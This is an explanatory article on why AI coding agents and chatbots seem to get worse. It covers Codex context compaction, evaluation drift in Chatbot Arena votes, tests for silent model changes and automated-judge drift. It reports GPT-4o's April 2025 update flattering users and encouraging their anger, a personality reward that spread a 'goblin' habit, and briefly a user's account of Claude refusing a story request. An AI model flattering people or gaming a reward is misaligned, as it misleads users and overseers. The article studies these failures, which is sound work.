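The finding most relevant to laziness concerned compaction. When a conversation has almost filled the context window, Codex has the model summarise it, clears the conversation, and starts again from the summary. If the summary leaves out one of the user's requirements, the model may leave it out of the work. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell as compactions in a session increased, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, which made their setups more complicated. The service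 could therefore get worse for many people even if the model didn't change.

Codex also seemed slow to users because OpenAI had designed it to be persistent, which is close to the opposite of lazy. When a task ran out of time, the model would try again with a longer limit.

*Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026) describes a fault that OpenAI's internal inquiry missed. The fault was in startup code that OpenAI released for Codex on 1 October 2025. It was still there when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October, and it remained until johnzfitch, a developer, reported it in January 2026. The fault cannot have caused the complaints from September, and how much it added to later ones is unclear.

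### Training that spread flattery and goblins

The causes described above lay outside the model. OpenAI has also reported two cases in which training changed the model's conversational style, and these more closely resemble the supposed trade-off between human-like behaviour and usefulness.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage their anger. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

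The weight given to each reward can decide which answer scores higher. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins by 9.0 to 7.8 if user feedback counts for a fifth of its value, but the flattering answer wins by 15 to 13 if user feedback counts in full. OpenAI has said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

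Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and others were concerned about its tone and style. None of the evaluations required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later admitted that this "was the wrong call".

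The model's warmer manner may not have caused its poorer advice, although the case resembles the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which making models warmer made them less useful. Rewarding approval could have produced both changes, because people tend to like being agreed with and being spoken to kindly. OpenAI's account also contains no sign of omitted work. And if usefulness is measured by users' preferences, the early tests suggested that the update was an improvement. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that even desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects".

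OpenAI investigated the later, stranger case more thoroughly. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced the habit to training for a personality called "Nerdy", which users could select if they wanted a playful mentor. Answers in this style made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest.

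In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward designed for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to answers to the same problems that didn't. OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for that personality, but the habit of mentioning these creatures grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without that prompt. Some of the model's answers then became training examples, which reinforced the habit. Employees noticed it in GPT-5.5 while testing the model in Codex, although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. The company had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit.

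The training claim can explain lazy code only if a manner learned for conversation carries over into programming. The goblins show that this can happen, at least with a verbal habit, but OpenAI did not report that the model solved fewer tasks or left more of them unfinished. It would be useful to run a similar analysis of placeholders, measuring how often a personality reward favours incomplete code over complete code for the same problem.

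### Where the causes lay

The table sorts the main causes by layer. "Serving" covers the hardware and software that run the model, and "settings" includes the system prompt.

| Case | Cause | Layer | Likely to cause omitted work? | Link to human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, August to September 2025 | Misdirected requests and faulty choice of tokens | Serving | Only indirectly | None |
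| Codex, autumn 2025 | Older hardware and a formatting bug | Serving | Only indirectly | None |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Repeated summaries of long sessions | Harness | Yes | None |
| Claude Code, March to April 2026 | Lower default effort | Settings | Yes | None |
| Claude Code, March to April 2026 | Loss of earlier reasoning | Harness | Yes | None |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Length limit | Settings | Yes, especially in explanations and reports | Short replies |
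| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Reward for users' approval | Training | No sign of it | Agreeable manner |
| GPT-5.1 and later | Reward for a playful personality | Training | No sign of it | Playful manner |

The causes most likely to make an agent leave work out have no link to human-likeness. The length limit is a partial exception, because brief replies were the strongest sign of a human in the Turing-test study by Hasan and colleagues. But Anthropic introduced the limit to reduce the amount of text and did not ask the model to sound more like a person. An agent limited to 25 words between actions may well sound more mechanical. The 3% drop is therefore better evidence that pressure for brevity can reduce quality, as in the experiments with length penalties, than that a human-like manner does.

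These cases cannot be used to estimate how often each kind of cause occurs, because they come from two companies, which chose what to investigate and publish, mostly after loud complaints. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not usually share so much technical detail, and Fortune reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to the problems of spring 2026. Companies can more easily admit a bug they have already fixed than a deliberate cut in computing costs. A gradual effect of training is also harder to trace than a change with a release date.

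## User complaints and changing yardsticks

Anthropic's investigation confirmed that something had gone wrong with Claude Code, but most complaints about chatbots never lead to an investigation. Some of the decline people report may be evaluation drift, in which the way people judge the model changes rather than the model itself.

Simon Willison has accepted both kinds of explanation. In July 2023, during the argument over whether GPT-4 had got worse, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were seeing more flaws "now that the novelty has worn off". In April 2026, he accepted that the complaints about Claude Code were well founded. He estimated that he spent more time in sessions he had left idle, which the caching bug affected, than in new ones. The two views are compatible because they concern different products almost three years apart. But the first was a guess, and he noted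 at the time that OpenAI published too little about its changes for anyone to build on its models with confidence.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The best evidence on changing standards comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a prompt and read answers from two unnamed models. They then vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. (This is a different Chen from the one who compared GPT-4's snapshots.)

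For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The rate depends on the method, and the team's month-by-month estimates give a slower rise of about 1.2 points a month, or 17.8 points over 15 months.

The team explains the votes with a simple rule:

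```
vote "both are bad" if max(quality of A, quality of B) < threshold
```

Suppose a voter rates two answers 6 and 8. If their threshold is 7, they pick the second answer. If the threshold rises to 9, they reject both, although neither answer has changed and the second is still better. The votes from 2024 fit this account. Rejections kept rising, but when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January.

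Changes in who voted can't explain the whole rise. Individual voters who were active for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, although the site tracked voters by network address, so one "voter" could be several people. Newcomers' first recorded votes also became harsher, by 1.25 points a month.

Fading novelty may account for part of the rise. Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers. But even after the team adjusted for how often people had voted, the rejection rate rose by 1.50 points a month. Newcomers to the site may already have used other chatbots for months, so the study can't fully separate lost novelty from higher standards.

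The main doubt is that harder prompts could also make both answers fail. Adjusting for the type and difficulty of the prompts barely changed the result, and the rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. However, the data did not include the prompts themselves. On prompts that many people repeated, which come closest to a fixed test, the estimated rise was 1.61 points, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true figure could be zero.

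Rising standards can hide real progress. Across the whole site, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though an average model from the end of that period would be expected to score 78% against an average one from the start. Rising standards can also create a false trade-off. If chatbots sounded more human each year while users became harder to please, ratings of an unchanged model would fall as human-likeness rose, without either causing the other.

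The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo was one of several in the study whose answers changed little in length during their time on the site. This fits OpenAI's statement that it had not updated the model, though it doesn't show whether the snapshot was lazier than its predecessor. A rise of one or two points a month is too slow to explain by itself why complaints spread within a few weeks in late 2023.

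### New tasks, bad luck and who posts

Users' tasks change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on earlier prompts with models trained on prompts from the same period as the test. The models trained on earlier prompts lost more often as the gap between training and test grew. This shows that prompts move away from what a model learned, but not that they get harder.

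Harder tasks could easily produce more lazy code. Aider found that GPT-4 Turbo was lazy mostly on long tasks, so a user who went from requesting short functions to requesting whole programs would see more placeholders from the same model. Whether many users made that change in the autumn of 2023 is conjecture.

Old prompts can also make a new model look worse than it is, as they did in the 2023 study of bug reproduction.

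People may mistake chance variation for a trend. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) described Claude refusing to help with a story about aliens and religion, then complying when he used the same prompts in a new conversation. If he had tried only once in June and once in July, he could have taken the difference for a change in the model.

Users can have bad days even when a model's failure rate stays the same. If a model fails one request in ten and someone makes 20 requests a day, that person will see five or more failures on about one day in 23. With thousands of such users, some of them will see that many failures on any given day.

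Automatic monitoring can lead to the same mistake. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated the common practice of testing for a change after every new measurement, using the usual 5% threshold. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, but the chances add up. The method eventually reported a change in 75% of the simulated runs where none had occurred.

Disappointed users probably post more than satisfied ones, which makes the number of complaints a poor guide to the number of bad answers. Suppose one in 1,000 people who get a lazy answer posts about it. If a news story raises that to three in 1,000, the number of posts triples even if the model hasn't changed. Such an effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it for chatbots.

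### The complaints of July to November 2026

In late August 2026, the website The AI Downside, which collects criticism of AI, published two round-ups of Reddit posts within three days. *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) quoted users who found Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT wordier and less reliable. *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) quoted a user of the AI search service Perplexity who complained that answers had "gotten way shorter". Users found Claude too wordy in the first round-up and too terse in the second.

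These complaints describe different problems. If a single process were making all chatbots lazier, most complaints would probably describe the same one. They could all be accurate, because the users had different models, settings and tasks, and a long answer can leave out the requested work. One Gemini user wrote that only one point in six of a typical answer was relevant.

The round-ups prove only that people made these complaints. The site warned that forum posts "skew toward the annoyed". It also counted complaints about tighter Codex usage limits as examples of AI doing less, although a lower limit doesn't affect how complete each answer is.

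One of the posts suggests that comparing the same model through different services could help find a cause. A user found DeepSeek's model worse through another company's software but still good through DeepSeek's own API. If this one person's impression is right, the fault lay in the other software or service rather than in the model.

Readers of Grush's July article were divided too. Of 168 who voted in a poll about whether Claude was pushing back harder, 36% said it had become far too preachy, 14% had run into the problem once or twice, and 39% had seen no problem. People who choose to answer a poll in an article critical of Claude are not a representative sample of its users.

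By November, the complaints were about writing. Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, quoted the start-up investor Y Combinator, which said that models had become more robotic because the rewards that make them good at code also flatten their style. This would be a trade-off between human-likeness and usefulness, but with models becoming more useful and less human. Y Combinator gave no data and was looking for start-ups to fund in this area.

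Fogarty also described Parse's comparison of four ChatGPT models on 1,500 prompts. The newer models used "I'd" much more often. So users could find a chatbot more robotic while it spoke about itself more like a person. Because every model got the same prompts, this result is better evidence of a change than the complaints are, but it doesn't measure whether the models left work undone.

### How to check whether a model got worse

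A fair test needs fixed prompts, fixed settings and at least two runs of the old version, to show how often it disagrees with itself. Suppose a tester has 400 requests for whole programs. A script counts an answer as complete if it contains no placeholders and passes its tests. These are invented results:

| Comparison | Complete in first run | Complete in second run | Complete only in first | Complete only in second |
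|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, run twice | 320 | 318 | 14 | 12 |
| Old version, then new version | 320 | 302 | 29 | 11 |

Repeating the requests on the old version changed the results for 26 of them, or 6.5%. That is within the range Chen, Zaharia and Zou found when they repeated their GPT-3.5 runs. The new version's results differed from the old version's on 40 requests, but some of those differences would have occurred without a change of version.

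*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the requests where the two results differ. If the new version is no worse, each of these requests is like a coin toss between the two columns on the right. The chance of at least 14 heads in 26 tosses is 42%, so the two runs of the old version show no decline. The chance of at least 29 in 40 is 0.3%, so the new version probably got worse.

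Comparing only the totals of 320 and 302 would have missed this. If they had come from two unrelated sets of requests, the probability of a drop that large would be about 6% if nothing had changed, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The paired test is more sensitive because it removes the differences in difficulty between requests.

The tester should then rewrite the prompt for the new version and run it again to distinguish lazy output from a loss of ability.

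A test should also state the smallest change it could detect. In October 2026, Kaplan published an instrument that does this for "disposition drift", a change in tendencies such as seeking more resources than a task needs. His main tests have 30 questions, each in six wordings, and every model answers each wording twice. He defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size.

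In the example above, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the smallest detectable change is 4.4 points. The invented drop of 4.5 points is just large enough to detect. Detecting a change of 2.2 points would take four times as many requests, or 1,600.

In Kaplan's test of self-interest, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the same kind of answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. For harmful requests, which he tested with 35 single questions, it was 11 to 23 points. A test like that could miss a real 5-point change that users were noticing. Most of the noise came from the models being tested, not from the AI model that classified their answers, so adding questions would help more than finding a better classifier.

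Kaplan also found that a change can show up under one setting and not another. He trained a model on medical advice, 75% of which was harmful. Its self-interest score moved by 30 points with reasoning switched off, but by only about 1 point with reasoning on, which is too little to count as a change. A company that tests only with reasoning on could therefore miss a change that customers see with it off. Kaplan did not measure omitted work, but the same design would be suitable for measuring it.

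### Watching for silent changes

Running hundreds of coding tasks every hour is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect changes in a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. Even a slight change to a model shifts these probabilities. At the prices they used, checking one model every hour for a year costs about 14 cents.

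They tracked 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months in all and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on the 19 services that OpenAI ran itself. The method can't show whether a change made the answers better or worse. A setting that only makes a model stop earlier is one of the changes most likely to cause lazy answers, but the team points out that the method could miss it because the first token would stay the same.

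Many services don't reveal probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts where a tiny change in the model greatly alters its visible output, then keeps checking those prompts.

### Did a dated GPT-4o snapshot change in June 2026?

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* reported a silent update without this kind of monitoring. In the experiment, an AI agent tried 11 ways of approaching tasks and gave more weight to those that GPT-4o, the judge, preferred. The study measured how far preferences from text tasks carried over to tasks about images. The average for this measure fell from 1.18 in May 2026 to exactly zero in June, and the paper calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation".

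The zeros are evidence against an update. The agent chose its approaches partly at random and changed their weights after every comparison, so the weights should have ended up at least slightly different after different tasks, even if GPT-4o's preferences had changed. Perhaps the weights never changed because the judge's replies didn't arrive or the software couldn't read them. Zeros also appeared in 97% of runs in which a DeepSeek model judged its own answers and 83% of runs with a Qwen judge, so the cause may be the procedure or its software.

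Another possible cause is api2d, the reseller that supplied GPT-4o for the experiment, which could have switched models or changed a setting. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of whether they were the advertised model. This shows that the risk is real, but not that api2d switched models or changed a setting.

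The paper contains the strongest evidence against a lasting update. On 27 June, its author repeated the experiment with the same snapshot through another service, and the effect was strong again in all ten runs. If OpenAI had permanently changed the snapshot, the result should have stayed at zero. It is unclear how direct the access was, because one passage describes a rerun through this service as a completed test on the official API, while another says that nobody attempted such a test.

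Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same snapshot on OpenAI's own service from June to December 2025 and found no change. They did find a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. Their tracking ended too early to rule out an update in June 2026, but the difference between the two services shows that results from one supplier may not hold for another.

A quick check in June could have narrowed down the causes. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a model to pick from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so 250 requests, costing less than 5 cents, are usually enough to tell a substitute from the model a reseller advertises. But a new system prompt or other setting can also change the picks, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the reseller switched models.

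### When an automated judge changes

Companies increasingly have one AI model grade another's answers, and a change in the judge can look like a decline in the model it grades. Li tested this by giving a judge stricter instructions, including to choose the lower score when in doubt, and having it grade the same summaries again. The average score for coverage, which measures how much of the important content a summary includes, fell by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the model had started leaving things out.

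Li proposes keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already graded and having the current judge regrade some of them regularly. These answers never change, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. With 200 such answers, the method correctly identified the stricter judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries. The model had also got worse in half of these runs, but the method is designed to report only the change in the judge. A company would still have to fix the judge and test the model again.

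Newer judge models aren't always stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient, and the newer Gemma was stricter on a specially built test set but not clearly stricter on the other proposals.

The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. Replacing the old version with it changed 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30%. A judge like this could give the same score to a complete program and a template full of placeholders, which would make laziness seem to have disappeared.

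A judge's bias towards long answers also affects scores. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges had less of this bias but still had some. If a company switches to a less biased judge, padded answers may score lower and short ones higher, even if both contain the same amount of finished work. For code, a script that looks for placeholders and runs the program avoids this problem, provided the company doesn't change the script between versions of the chatbot.
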